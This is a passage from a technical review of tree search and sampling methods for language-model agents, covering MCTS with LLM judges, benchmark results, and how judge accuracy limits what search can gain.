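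With the 7-billion-parameter version of the model, adding more tests of the same kind raised accuracy only from 77.0% to 78.0%, a gain of about one or two problems. Checking the programs' robustness separately, without relying on the false statement, raised it to as much as 82.4%, still a gain of only about eight problems. In this setting, the false statements had hardly increased how often the tests missed an available correct program (12.8%, compared with 12.4% without them), so the separate check was mostly fixing ordinary weaknesses in the tests. The result supports using a different source of evidence instead of more of the same, but it is weaker evidence about shared misunderstandings.

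### Training agents to reflect

Reflexion relies on a model's existing ability to diagnose its failures. The alternative is to train that ability, which, unlike Reflexion, changes the model's weights. In *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) built 557 simulated tool environments and made the tools fail in ways they had observed in real use, such as timeouts. They compared successful and failed attempts at the same tasks and turned the differences into 1,170 short recovery rules.

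To make training examples, they returned an agent to the moment before its first mistake, gave it the relevant rule and let it continue. They kept only the attempts that a verifier confirmed were successful, then deleted the rule from the prompt so the agent learned to recover without being told how. In other examples, the agent restarted the task or received a correction from a simulated user. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to update the model's weights based on a verifier's scores for new attempts, some of which involved failing tools.

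The starting model, Qwen3-8B, averaged 40.2 on five tests of tool use. Prompting it with Reflexion raised the average to 44.7, although its score on one test fell from 11.4 to 6.8. The trained model, Agent-Reflex, averaged 58.6. Agent-World, which trains the same starting model in simulated environments without special reflection examples, reached 53.6, so not all of Agent-Reflex's gain comes from learning to reflect. On a separate test with unreliable tools and users, Agent-Reflex scored 29.1, compared with 13.7 for prompted Reflexion. Of the three kinds of training examples, removing those that began just before a mistake lowered the score on this test the most.

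## Monte Carlo tree search with a judge as the value estimate

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) keeps every state it has reached, returns to whichever seems most worth revisiting, and updates each state's value as results come in. In contrast, Reflexion starts every attempt from the beginning, and breadth-first Tree of Thoughts never returns to a state it has deleted. MCTS comes from game-playing programs, including AlphaGo, which used it to choose moves.

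### The four steps

MCTS repeats a cycle of four steps until it finds a solution or runs out of budget:

1. Selection: the search starts at the root and moves down the tree, taking the branch with the highest selection score at each node, until it reaches a node with no branches.
2. Expansion: the generator proposes several next steps from that node, and each becomes a new branch.
3. Evaluation: the search estimates the value of a new state, for example by asking a judge.
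4. Backpropagation: the search passes this value back up to the root. Every node on the path adds one to its visit count and includes the new value in its average.

The usual selection score, known as UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), is

Q + c × √(ln N / n)

Q is the average value returned through the branch, n is the number of visits to the branch, and N is the number of visits to its parent node. The function ln is the natural logarithm, and c is a constant the user chooses. Q favours branches that have done well so far, while the second term favours those the search has rarely visited. A larger c gives the second term more weight.

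Suppose that N is 10 and c is 1. Branch A has an average of 0.80 over 6 visits, and branch B has an average of 0.55 over 3. (The tenth visit was to the parent itself, before it had any branches.) Their scores are

A: 0.80 + √(2.303 / 6) = 0.80 + 0.619 = 1.419

B: 0.55 + √(2.303 / 3) = 0.55 + 0.876 = 1.426

The search explores B, although A has a much higher average. If this visit returns a value of 0.95, B's average rises to (3 × 0.55 + 0.95) / 4 = 0.65. The parent now has 11 visits, A scores 1.432 and B scores 1.424, so the search goes back to A.

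Now suppose the judge overrates everything in A by 0.1. A's average is 0.90 and its score is 1.519, so the search explores A instead of B. If the averages stay the same, it visits A twice before visiting B. By the parent's 50th visit, B has received about 9 visits, compared with about 12 if the judge had been right. This does much less harm than deleting B, but more visits to A won't correct the judge's bias.

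### Where the value comes from

In its original form, MCTS estimates a state's value by playing on from it until the game ends, often with random moves. For a language model, a playout means finishing the answer and testing it. The average of many playouts approaches the state's true value, but each playout requires a complete answer, and a few playouts give only a rough estimate. If a state leads to success 30% of the time, an estimate from ten playouts has a standard error of 14 percentage points.

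A value network is a model trained to predict the final result from an unfinished state. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, uses one instead of playouts. The network produces an estimate in a single calculation, but it needs many finished attempts with known results to learn from, and it may not work on kinds of task it wasn't trained on.

A judge needs only a prompt, so it can score states in a task for which nobody has collected results, but it may be unreliable on unfinished answers. Many systems therefore combine sources of value estimates, such as a judge for unfinished states and a test for finished ones.

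Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed these systems in *When LLM Meets Tree Search* and concluded that tree search works best when something can reliably check the finished answer, as in mathematics and programming. They say studies of MCTS in those fields routinely report gains of 10% to 40% over greedy decoding, in which the model writes one answer by always taking the most probable token. Greedy decoding is a weak baseline because the search uses many times more computation.

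### RAP: searching an imagined world

*Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) introduced RAP (Reasoning via Planning), one of the first systems to combine MCTS with a language model. RAP uses the same model to propose actions and predict their effects. It never acts in a real environment, so it can return to any earlier state, but its predictions may be wrong.

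One test of RAP used Blocksworld, a puzzle in which the player rearranges up to five blocks into given stacks. The value of a move combined the model's log probability for the move with the number of goal conditions met by the predicted state. A state that met all of them received a very large bonus.

| Method | 2-step puzzles | 4-step puzzles | 6-step puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B, chain-of-thought | 17% | 2% | 0% |
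| LLaMA-33B, any of ten attempts correct | 23% | 7% | 0% |
| GPT-4, chain-of-thought | 50% | 63% | 40% |
| LLaMA-33B, RAP with 20 iterations | 100% | 88% | 42% |

LLaMA-33B was much weaker than GPT-4, so this is a large effect. But RAP also had help that chain-of-thought didn't, since it chose only among legal moves and compared each predicted state with the goal. It didn't use a judge for this result. When Hao and colleagues tested the rewards separately, apparently on the 4-step puzzles, RAP solved 46% using only the move's probability, 21% using only the count of goal conditions met, and 14% using only the model's own verdict on whether a step was correct. Adding that verdict to the other two rewards raised success from 88% to 91%, or about two puzzles.

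The judge had a larger part in school mathematics (GSM8K), where each action is a smaller question that helps to answer the main one. The reward for a step was

r = r₁^α × r₂^(1−α)

Here r₁ is the model's own estimate of whether the smaller question is helpful. The model answers that question several times, and r₂ is the share of its answers that match the most common one. The weight α lies between 0 and 1. If r₁ is 0.8, r₂ is 0.6 and α is 0.5, the reward is 0.69. A branch's Q is the highest average reward along any path that continues from it.

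With ten iterations, RAP answered 48.6% of the problems correctly, compared with 46.8% for a majority vote over ten chain-of-thought answers. Combining the answers from its iterations raised RAP's accuracy to 51.6%. However, one RAP iteration takes more computation than one chain-of-thought answer, because it considers several smaller questions and answers each of them several times. The judge also contributed little to the gain at ten iterations. On 300 problems, adding r₁ to r₂ raised accuracy from 35.0% to 41.0% with one iteration, but only from 44.7% to 45.0%, or one problem, with ten.

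The best evidence for RAP's judge comes from PrOntoQA, a set of logic problems, where the judge's verdicts were the only reward. RAP got 94.2% of the answers right, compared with 89.8% for a majority vote over 20 chains of thought. Its whole proof was correct 78.8% of the time, compared with 64.8% for a single chain. Each step in these problems applies one stated rule to one fact, which probably makes a wrong step easy to recognize.

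### LATS: judging after acting

Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, replaced RAP's imagined world with a real one. In their method, LATS, the agent carries out each proposed action, such as looking up a Wikipedia article, and the judge scores the new state after seeing the response. The value of a new state is

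V = λ × LM + (1 − λ) × SC

LM is the judge's score for the work so far. SC (self-consistency) is higher for an action that the generator proposed several times from the same state. The weight λ was 0.5 for HotPotQA and the Game of 24, and 0.8 for programming and online shopping. For example, if the judge gives a state 0.7 and two of five samples proposed the action that led to it, SC is 0.4, assuming SC is simply that share. With λ at 0.5, the state's value is then 0.55.

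The search then continues from the best new state until the attempt ends, and passes the actual result back up the tree. After a failure, the model writes a reflection like those in Reflexion. Both the generator and the judge read it in later iterations.

On HotPotQA, LATS and Reflexion both had the advantage of feedback from the environment on whether each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 answered 63% of 100 questions correctly with LATS, using up to 50 attempts per question. Reflexion reached 51%, and ReAct, a simple agent that alternates between reasoning and acting, reached 32%. More attempts don't explain the gap, since taking the best of 250 separate ReAct attempts raised its accuracy to only 42%.

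| Version of LATS | HotPotQA accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete | 63% |
| Without reflections | 58% |
| With depth-first search instead of MCTS | 42% |
| Without the judge's score | 37% |

Without the judge's score, LATS answered 26 fewer questions correctly and did no better than separate attempts. It needed a judge to decide where to search, even with an answer key to determine when to stop. Removing reflections lost only five questions, which could be chance. LATS's lead over other tree searches is less certain, because the paper reports both 39% and 49% for Tree of Thoughts on what seems to be the same test.

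For programming, each action was a complete program, and the result sent up the tree was the share of four model-written tests that it passed. GPT-3.5 solved 83.8% of HumanEval with LATS and 68.1% with Reflexion. With GPT-4, the scores were 92.7% and 91.0%, a difference of about three problems.

The search helped in WebShop, where Reflexion's notes had been of little use. The average score, which gives credit for each requirement a purchase meets, was 75.9 for LATS and 64.2 for Reflexion. The share of purchases that met every requirement rose only from 35% to 38%, a difference of one or two of the 50 tasks.

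### Search agents on the web

*Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) tested search on working imitations of real websites, including shops, forums and classified ads. It used best-first search, which differs from MCTS in that it gives no bonus to rarely tried branches and doesn't average later results into a branch's value.

The judge, GPT-4o, sees the task, the agent's actions and screenshots of the pages it has visited. It decides whether the agent has succeeded (1 point), has not succeeded but is on the right track (0.5), or has failed (0). The value of a state is the average of 20 verdicts. If 4 verdicts are success, 10 are on track and 6 are failure, the value is (4 + 5) / 20 = 0.45.

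The agent tries up to five actions from each state it expands. It expands at most 20 states, stopping earlier if a score is high enough, then goes to the best state it has found. Search raised GPT-4o's success rate from 18.9% to 26.4% on the 910 tasks of VisualWebArena, which require understanding images, and from 15.0% to 19.2% on the 812 tasks of WebArena.

Koh and colleagues then varied the source of the value on 200 VisualWebArena tasks.

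| Source of value | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No search | 24.5% |
| GPT-4o, 1 verdict | 28.5% |
| LLaVA (a smaller open model), 20 verdicts | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o, 5 verdicts | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o, 20 verdicts | 37.0% |
| Ground truth | 43.5% |

Using the GPT-4o judge as the value estimate added 12.5 percentage points, compared with 19 for ground truth. A judge that recognized partial progress perfectly might do better than ground truth, which only indicates whether the task is complete.

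Asking the judge 20 times helped a great deal, although repeated calls had added little accuracy in the studies of judges on fixed pairs. This may be because a single verdict here has only three possible values, so many states tie, and one mistaken "success" can end the search. Averaging 20 verdicts breaks ties and makes stopping by mistake much less likely.

Part of the benefit does not require a tree. When the agent made several complete attempts and the same judge picked the best, success levelled off at about 30% after seven attempts. Tree search with a budget of five states reached 32.0%, using about the same computation as five attempts. With that much computation, the lead is only a few tasks out of 200. The clearer advantage of tree search is that it kept improving with a larger budget.

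### Which actions an agent can undo

All of these methods assume the agent can return to an earlier state. This is trivial for text, because a program only has to give the model the earlier text again. Zhou and colleagues cite this as the reason MCTS suits so many language tasks. An agent that edits code or a spreadsheet can restore a saved copy of the files, and an agent on a virtual machine can return to a snapshot, provided it hasn't changed anything outside the machine.

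Test websites are also easy to reset, because the researchers run them. To return to an earlier state, Koh and colleagues' agent resets the environment and repeats the actions that led there. The browser's back button isn't enough, because it can lose the scroll position and any text the agent has typed.

On a live website, the agent can't reset the server. It can close a menu or return to a search page, but it can't unsend a message, and it may be unable to cancel an order or recover a deleted file. Even harmless steps may fail when repeated if the page has changed.

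*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) presents a search agent designed to handle this problem. The agent distinguishes temporary changes, such as scrolling or opening a menu, from persistent ones, such as submitting a form. Before an action, simple rules flag button clicks and Enter key presses as possibly destructive, unless the button has a harmless label such as "search". After the action, the agent checks what the browser sent to the server. It treats requests that submit, change or delete data as destructive and those that only fetch data as safe.

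The agent postpones destructive actions while safe ones remain promising. Once it takes a destructive action, it discards the earlier states and makes the current page the new root of the tree. To return to a state that is still valid, it opens a second browser tab, goes to the nearest page with a stable address and repeats the remaining steps there. It compares the page with a stored copy before each step and gives up if they don't match, leaving the original tab as it was.

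These rules protect the search more than the user. If the agent buys the wrong item, the check afterwards correctly marks the old states as invalid, but the shop already has the order. The rules can also misclassify actions, because some sites send a "submit" request just to load results, and a badly designed link can delete something with a request that looks like a fetch. Koh and colleagues suggest blocking destructive actions during the search, or trying them out in a learned model of the site, which would be closer to RAP.

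Dihan and colleagues also chose best-first search, because they think MCTS playouts require too many page loads and resets on the web. Their agent, WebOperator, completed 54.6% of WebArena's tasks with GPT-4o. The earlier search agent completed 19.2%, but WebOperator also filters out invalid actions, merges duplicates and varies the generator's prompts. An agent without tree search had already reached 45.7% by 2024, so these figures don't show how much of the gain came from search.

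### Scoring sibling actions together

*Agent Alpha* (Tang, Chen and Lan, 2026) presents an MCTS agent that operates a desktop computer. The paper changes both how the judge scores states and how those scores move up the tree.

A judge that scores each action separately may give 0.7 to a good click and 0.75 to a slightly worse one, because nothing keeps its scale consistent. Agent Alpha's judge sees all the actions tried from one state, along with their results, and scores them together from −1 to 1. It is prompted to look for small differences and avoid identical scores. Before the scoring, the agent removes duplicate actions, such as two clicks a few pixels apart on the same button, so they don't take up places in the tree.

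The other change concerns backpropagation. Standard MCTS gives a node the average of the values from below it, while Agent Alpha gives it the maximum. Suppose that one action leads to five states worth 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and another leads to five states worth 0.4 each. The averages are 0.26 and 0.40, so the standard rule prefers the second action. The maximum prefers the first, which makes sense if the agent needs only one path that works. The selection rule becomes

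Q_max + c × √(N / (n + 1))

where Q_max is the highest score found below the action, N is the total number of visits to all the actions from that state, and n is the number of visits to this one. Without the logarithm, the bonus for neglected actions grows faster than in UCT.

Tang and colleagues tested each change with GPT-5-mini on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in real desktop programs. The complete system solved 64.3% of the tasks. It solved 58.0% with separate scoring and 45.4% when it backpropagated averages instead of maximums. Averaging made the tree search worse than reranking on these tasks, since Agent S3, which makes three complete attempts without tree search and picks the best, solved 54.3%.

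Like reranking, taking the maximum favors states the judge has overrated, a drawback this test doesn't measure. If 20 states are equally good and the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest score will be about 0.19 too high on average. Joint scoring only partly helps, because the maximum from one group of siblings is still compared with the maximum from another group, which the judge scored separately. In their survey, Wei and colleagues suggest choosing the rule by task: the maximum for code with reliable tests, an average or sum for mathematics, and the minimum for chains of retrieved facts, where one error makes the answer wrong.

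Agent Alpha solved 77.3% of OSWorld tasks with GPT-5.2, compared with 72.6% for Agent S3, which used a different model and chose from ten attempts. When both used the same model, Agent Alpha led by ten points, but its successful runs averaged 1,117 seconds, compared with 313 for Agent S3. The paper's abstract describes the computation as equivalent, which doesn't fit these times.

The paper also proves a limit on how much the search loses by trying inferior actions. The proof covers a rule that uses averages and a different bonus, so it gives little information about the rule that Agent Alpha uses.

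### Scoring progress on a fixed budget

Judges often overrate unfinished work. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Reason Better*, therefore ask the judge how much the latest step added, instead of how good the whole state is. The new state's value is its parent's value plus this change, kept within fixed limits:

V(new) = V(parent) + Δ

If a web search only returns facts the agent already has, Δ should be zero or negative, and the agent tries something different. If Δ is positive, the agent continues along the same path, and once the value passes a threshold, it writes an answer.

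Their system, the Budget-Aware Value Tree, also replaces UCT. UCT takes no account of how much budget is left, so it may still be exploring when the money runs out. Here the chance of choosing a state is proportional to

V^(1/r)

where r is the share of the budget that remains, counting tokens or tool calls, whichever is closer to running out. Take two states with values of 0.8 and 0.4. With the full budget, r is 1 and the search chooses the better state 67% of the time. With a quarter left, the exponent is 4 and it chooses that state 94% of the time.

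Li and colleagues compared this method with a majority vote over separate attempts on four sets of questions that require combining facts from several documents. With the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B and 5 tool calls, the tree search answered 33.8% of questions correctly, while the vote answered 19.4%. The vote needed 20 calls to reach 33.4%. Part of the tree search's advantage with 5 calls may come from a safeguard that forces it to answer when it is about to run out of calls, since an attempt that doesn't finish contributes nothing to a vote.

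With 10 tool calls, they added the parts one at a time:

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Majority vote, no tree | 26.8% |
| Tree, next state chosen at random | 21.5% |
| Tree with the judge's values | 30.9% |
| Tree with the judge's values and the budget rule | 38.8% |

Tree search without a judge performed worse than no tree search because it spread a small budget over many weak paths. This agrees with the LATS result. The budget rule improved performance nearly as much as the judge did, so a system can lose the benefit of good value estimates by choosing states badly.

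This test doesn't compare scores for progress with ordinary scores, so it can't show that scoring progress corrects overrating. Scoring progress might make the problem worse on long paths. If the judge overrates every step by 0.05, the value of a state six steps down is 0.30 too high, and the search will favour long paths over short ones. Li and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, the search is very likely to reach a state above the threshold if its budget is large enough. But the threshold applies to the judge's values, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct.

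### When a larger search does worse

In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) found that more search can make results worse, even though a larger tree contains everything in the smaller one. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B, a small model from 2023, on each task. The values came from a trained value network rather than a prompted judge. To train this network, they sampled many solutions to each practice problem and labelled them by whether the final answer was right.

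The ReSCALE paper compares an AlphaZero-style search with ReSCALE, its own version of that search, using the same model and value network for both. Accuracy at each budget is an average over several settings.

| Task and method | Small budget | Medium budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, AlphaZero-style | 56.0% | 56.7% | 53.6% |
| GSM8K, ReSCALE | 55.1% | 57.9% | 58.4% |
| Game of 24, AlphaZero-style | 74.4% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
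| Game of 24, ReSCALE | 71.6% | 83.4% | 85.3% |

On GSM8K, the medium budget was 6,000 to 8,000 tokens per problem and the large budget was 16,000 to 18,000. With the large budget, the AlphaZero-style search was about as accurate as using the same value network to pick the best of 32 complete answers, which reached 53.4% with 3,500 tokens.

Ugadiarov and colleagues blame the way the search selects actions, not the value estimates. In trees that had led to wrong answers, they found that most visits had gone to a few actions. The search then favoured the most visited action as its next step, which reinforced early preferences, and larger search budgets made this worse.

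ReSCALE uses Sequential Halving at the root. With 8 possible actions and 24 simulations, it gives each action one simulation and drops the worse half. The remaining four get two simulations each, then the last two get four each, and ReSCALE selects the better one. This prevents any action from taking most of the budget before the others have been adequately tested. ReSCALE also adds random noise (Gumbel noise) to the actions' scores to vary which actions are considered. In a separate test on GSM8K, the full method reached 60.1% accuracy. Accuracy fell by 4.7 points without Sequential Halving and by 1.7 without the noise.

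Since the value network stayed the same, this is good evidence that the selection rule caused the decline. It doesn't show that the values were accurate. Concentrating visits on one action does the most harm when the network has overrated that action, so better values might also have prevented the decline, but the paper doesn't test this. The new rule stopped the larger search from doing harm, but the extra search still helped very little. On GSM8K, moving from the medium to the large budget more than doubled the tokens and raised ReSCALE's score by half a point, less than the variation between settings.

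## How accurate a judge must be for search to pay

LATS and the Budget-Aware Value Tree both lost their advantage over separate attempts when researchers removed the judge's scores. But a bad judge can steer a search away from good states. Even in the simplest kind of search, how accurate the judge must be depends on how often the generator is right and which mistakes the judge makes.

### Sampling until the judge accepts

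Suppose a generator keeps writing complete answers to one question until the judge accepts one, which the system then returns. Let p be the share of the generator's answers that are correct. The judge accepts a share TPR of the correct answers (its true positive rate, or sensitivity) and a share FPR of the wrong ones (its false positive rate).

Take 1,000 answers with p = 0.2, TPR = 0.9 and FPR = 0.1. The judge accepts 180 of the 200 correct answers and 80 of the 800 wrong ones. The returned answer is equally likely to be any of these 260, so it is correct 180/260 = 69% of the time. In general,

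accuracy = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

On a harder question with p = 0.05, the same judge accepts 45 correct answers and 95 wrong ones out of 1,000, so only 32% of the accepted answers are correct.

The number of samples doesn't appear in this formula. More samples make it more likely that the judge accepts something, but they don't change the share of accepted answers that are correct. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the success rate for a fixed number of samples N when the system picks at random among the accepted ones:

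success = ceiling × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Here s is the share of all answers that the judge accepts, which is 0.26 in the first example. Success is 18% with one sample, 54% with five and 66% with ten, and it never exceeds 69%, however many samples are drawn. Ten samples include a correct answer 89% of the time, so the judge often fails to select a correct answer when there is one.

The formula is easier to use in terms of odds. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by TPR / FPR, which is 9 for this judge. Odds of 1 to 4 (p = 0.2) become 9 to 4, and odds of 1 to 19 (p = 0.05) become 9 to 19. To be right 95% of the time, the system needs odds of 19 to 1, so the ratio must be 76 when p is 0.2 and 361 when p is 0.05. A judge that accepts 90% of correct answers could then accept at most 1.2% of wrong answers when p is 0.2 and 0.25% when p is 0.05. The requirement is strictest on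 hard questions, where people most want search to help.

The formula assumes that the samples are independent and that the judge's error rates stay the same from one sample to the next. It also applies to one question at a time, so using the average p over many questions can give the wrong ceiling. If p is 0.39 on half the questions and 0.01 on the rest, the average p is 0.2, which gives a ceiling of 69%. The actual ceilings are 85% and 8%, which average 47%. Real questions differ this much in difficulty. Iyengar found that Llama-3-8B was right in 27% of its attempts at 128 competition problems. If the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts would have solved 96% of them. Ten attempts actually solved 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

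Sampling can do harm if wrong answers are penalized. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used HumanEval's ordinary tests as the verifier and a much larger set of hidden tests as the ground truth. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong program that passed the ordinary tests lost up to 8, and giving up scored 0. Even with no points deducted for extra attempts, the best number of attempts was often below 10, and for weak models it could be zero. Problems that need many attempts tend to be hard, and a program that passes the ordinary tests on a hard problem is more likely to be wrong.

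### Two judges and one threshold

A judge that is more accurate on a balanced test can be worse at selecting correct answers during search. Suppose judge A accepts 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, while judge B accepts 50% and 1%. On a test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, A scores 92.5% and B scores 74.5%. But when only 5% of the generator's answers are correct, 33% of the answers A accepts are right, compared with 72% for B. B needs about 29 samples to accept one answer, roughly four times as many as the 7 that A needs.

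If a judge returns a score, raising the threshold for acceptance makes it stricter. In *ROC-n-reroll*, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved that as the threshold rises, accuracy comes to depend only on the answers with the highest scores, since the judge accepts nothing else. If a correct answer is three times as likely as a wrong one to score near the top, and p, the share of generated answers that are correct, is 0.2, accuracy levels off at 43%. If some correct answers score higher than every wrong one, accuracy can reach 100%.

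With a small sampling budget, the threshold for accepting an answer has to be low, so performance depends on how well the judge rejects the worst answers. A judge may be good at that but bad at telling the best answers apart, or the reverse, so Dorner and colleagues show that results with a few samples can't predict results with many. On one school mathematics question, two judges gave similar accuracy with few samples but very different accuracy with more. Reranking approaches the same limit as raising the threshold, but under mild assumptions it performs worse than using a threshold with the same average number of samples.

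Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, express the result as a share of the possible improvement. If the system can sample for as long as it likes, that share is

p × (TPR − FPR) / s

In the example with p = 0.2, the judge captures 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.26 = 62% of the possible improvement, raising accuracy from 20% to 69% where a perfect judge would raise it to 100%. With p = 0.05, the same judge captures only 29%. If the judge accepts right and wrong answers equally often, there is no improvement.

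### The 90% result

The best-known estimate of how accurate a judge must be for tree search comes from Chen and colleagues, who divided search into a generator, a judge and a search procedure. They simulated judges of different accuracy with an oracle that knew the correct results but chose at random, for each score, whether to return the true score or 1 minus that score. CodeLlama-13B, a small coding model, wrote database queries for 400 questions from the Spider dataset and 300 from the harder Bird dataset, and short programs for 500 school mathematics problems.

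When the simulated judge was right 80% of the time or less, tree search did worse than reranking and iterative correction on all three sets. At 90%, its results rose sharply and it began to beat the other two methods. Iterative correction usually did no better than reranking until the judge was perfect. Tree search also took at least 10 to 20 times as long as the other methods, mainly because the generator had to complete each partial program before the judge could score it.

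The rule that tree search needs a judge with about 90% accuracy comes from these results. With one small generator, tree search began to beat reranking when the judge's accuracy was somewhere between 80% and 90%. Even with a perfect judge, tree search had a statistically significant lead over reranking only on Spider.

The researchers then replaced the simulation with real judges. They measured these by pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the correct program scored higher than the wrong one. Here are the results on Spider, where the generator alone answered 62.3% of questions correctly:

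| Judge | Pairwise accuracy | Reranking | Iterative correction | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 67.0% | 58.3% | 52.7% | 56.2% |
| GPT-3.5, shown the query's results | 90.0% | 67.0% | 67.5% | 66.0% |
| Fine-tuned CodeLlama-13B, shown the results | 88.5% | 70.3% | 68.0% | 67.5% |
| Oracle | 100% | 71.0% | 76.0% | 76.2% |

Running the query and showing GPT-3.5 the first rows of the result raised its accuracy as a judge from 67% to 90%, a large gain from a check that takes little compute. But with this judge, tree search still didn't beat reranking, so in 2024 a real judge had already reached the supposed accuracy threshold without making tree search worthwhile.

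Part of the reason is that the two accuracy figures measure different things. Suppose a simulated judge with 90% accuracy scores a right program (true score 1) and a wrong one (true score 0). It puts the right program ahead 81% of the time, ties them 18% of the time and puts the wrong one ahead 1% of the time. Its pairwise accuracy is therefore 81% if ties count as failures, or 90% if each tie counts as half a success. A real judge with 90% pairwise accuracy should have been at least as good, but it didn't help, probably because the simulated mistakes were random, while a real judge tends to make the same mistake about similar programs throughout the tree.

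Chen and colleagues examined the cases that reranking got right and the other methods got wrong. On every dataset, the judge had scored a wrong program above a correct one in at least half of them. Iterative correction on Spider had 37 such cases, and in 15 of them it found the correct query and then replaced it with a wrong one that scored higher.

### What judges added in JETTS

Zhou and colleagues tested judges inside search instead of simulating them. Their benchmark, JETTS, combines 10 fine-tuned judges of 7 to 70 billion parameters with 8 generators of similar sizes, on tasks in mathematics, programming and following instructions. It measures a judge's normalized helpfulness:

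h = (judge − greedy) / (oracle − greedy)

Greedy is the score of the generator's default answer, and oracle is the score from always choosing the best candidate. If the default answer is right 60% of the time, the best candidate 80%, and the judge's choice 63%, then h is 0.15, because the judge gains 3 of the 20 points available. Random choice scored −0.193 in reranking, because the default answer was usually better than an ordinary sample. A judge can therefore choose better than chance and still do worse than the default answer. Four of the ten judges had negative scores.

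In reranking, the best judge beat the best outcome reward model, but no judge reliably beat a majority vote on the two mathematics sets where voting was possible. The judges helped most on instruction-following tasks. On code, the default answer was usually better than the one they chose. An 8-billion-parameter judge tended to make a 70-billion-parameter generator worse at mathematics.

In beam search, which keeps the best few partial answers after each line, even the best judge did worse than a process reward model a tenth of its size. That model was trained on labelled steps in mathematics, so training on unfinished work probably mattered more than size.

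Zhou and colleagues also had six of the judges write critiques, which the generator used to revise its answer up to nine times. They compared the result with the default answer and with reranking ten samples, and recorded the lower of the two performance ratios. It was between 0.94 and just under 1 for every judge. This is a demanding test, because revision had to beat both alternatives to score above 1. But some critiques praised a wrong solution for being easy to follow, and others objected to the style of a correct one until the generator's revisions made it wrong.

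All ten judges are now old, and none was a frontier reasoning model. Their scores are weak evidence of what the best current judges would add, but measuring a judge by what it adds to a search is still sound.

### Why benchmark accuracy overstates usefulness in search

The candidates in a search usually come from one generator, which makes them harder to tell apart than RewardBench's pairs. A judge's correlation with reference scores can also overstate how well it chooses among such candidates. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts on a scale of 0 to 100. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the dataset's reference scores, but much of this came from recognizing that some prompts get better answers than others, which doesn't help it choose among answers to the same prompt. Within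 prompts, the correlation was 0.27, and choosing the highest-scoring answer captured only 21% of the gain that a perfect choice would have made over a random one.

Ties made this worse. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so two answers to the same prompt tied about two thirds of the time. When it compared the answers in 7,000 pairs directly, ties fell from 60% to 4%, and the share of the possible gain that it captured rose from 21% to 61%. Both the 21% and the 61% are inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer, and Landesberg found that direct comparison didn't always help as much with four candidates. But the 21% may also be too low, because if the reference scores are noisy, some of the "perfect" gain comes from picking answers that were scored too high by luck, which no judge could capture.

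Finer scores can also break ties. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) uses a judge's probabilities over many possible scores, repeats the evaluation and scores separate criteria. All three steps improved Gemini 2.5 Flash's choices between attempts at Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents. Repetition can only average out errors that differ between calls, although the paper says it averages out biases.

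Scoring unfinished answers adds another difficulty. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, a 2026 conference paper, starts from the observation that small errors in scoring partial outputs can grow during generation until the result fails completely. One possible remedy is to complete each partial answer before judging it. In JETTS, this helped seven of the ten judges on mathematics and hurt the other three, while on code it helped five and hurt five. A completed answer is easier to judge as right or wrong, but it shows only one way the partial answer could have continued.

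### Choosing the highest score selects mistakes

Searching for a high score also finds outputs that the judge overrates. Even a very accurate judge can fail this way. Suppose a generator is right 20% of the time and the judge gives every correct answer 9 out of 10. It gives nearly all wrong answers a lower score, but one sample in 100 is a wrong answer that gets 10. Given a correct answer and a wrong one, this judge would prefer the correct one 98.75% of the time. The highest-scoring of 10 samples is correct 81% of the time. With 100 samples this falls to 37%, and with 500 it falls below 1%, because at least one wrong answer almost always scores 10.

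Iyengar proves the general result that, as the number of samples grows, the accuracy of the top-scoring answer approaches the share of correct answers among those with the highest attainable score. You can't infer this share from average accuracy, because the share depends on a few extreme cases.

Real searches show a milder decline. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared beam search with independent sampling, using two 7-billion-parameter generators and two kinds of trained judge. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of the final solutions was correct. On school mathematics, beam search guided by a process reward model led by over 20 points with one final solution, but it was behind with 16 and trailed by about 5 points with 32. On harder competition problems, beam search guided by the other judge fell behind at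 4 solutions and trailed by about 20 points at 32.

In 77% to 89% of the failed searches that Yu and colleagues examined, the generator had produced a partial solution that could lead to the right answer, but the judge ranked it too low and the search pruned it. The same error occurred in the Game of 24 puzzle, where a search dropped the only solvable state. The losses were larger on harder problems and on problems unlike the judge's training examples. With 32 solutions, search trailed by 3 points on the easiest competition problems and by 24 on the hardest.

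This comparison favours independent sampling because it counts a problem as solved if any of 32 solutions is correct, which assumes that someone can recognize the correct one. Without an answer key, the same imperfect judge would have to choose among the 32, and some of the advantage would disappear. The comparison is fair for tasks with a reliable final check, such as executable tests. For those tasks, the results suggest using the judge lightly during the search and using the tests to choose the final solution.

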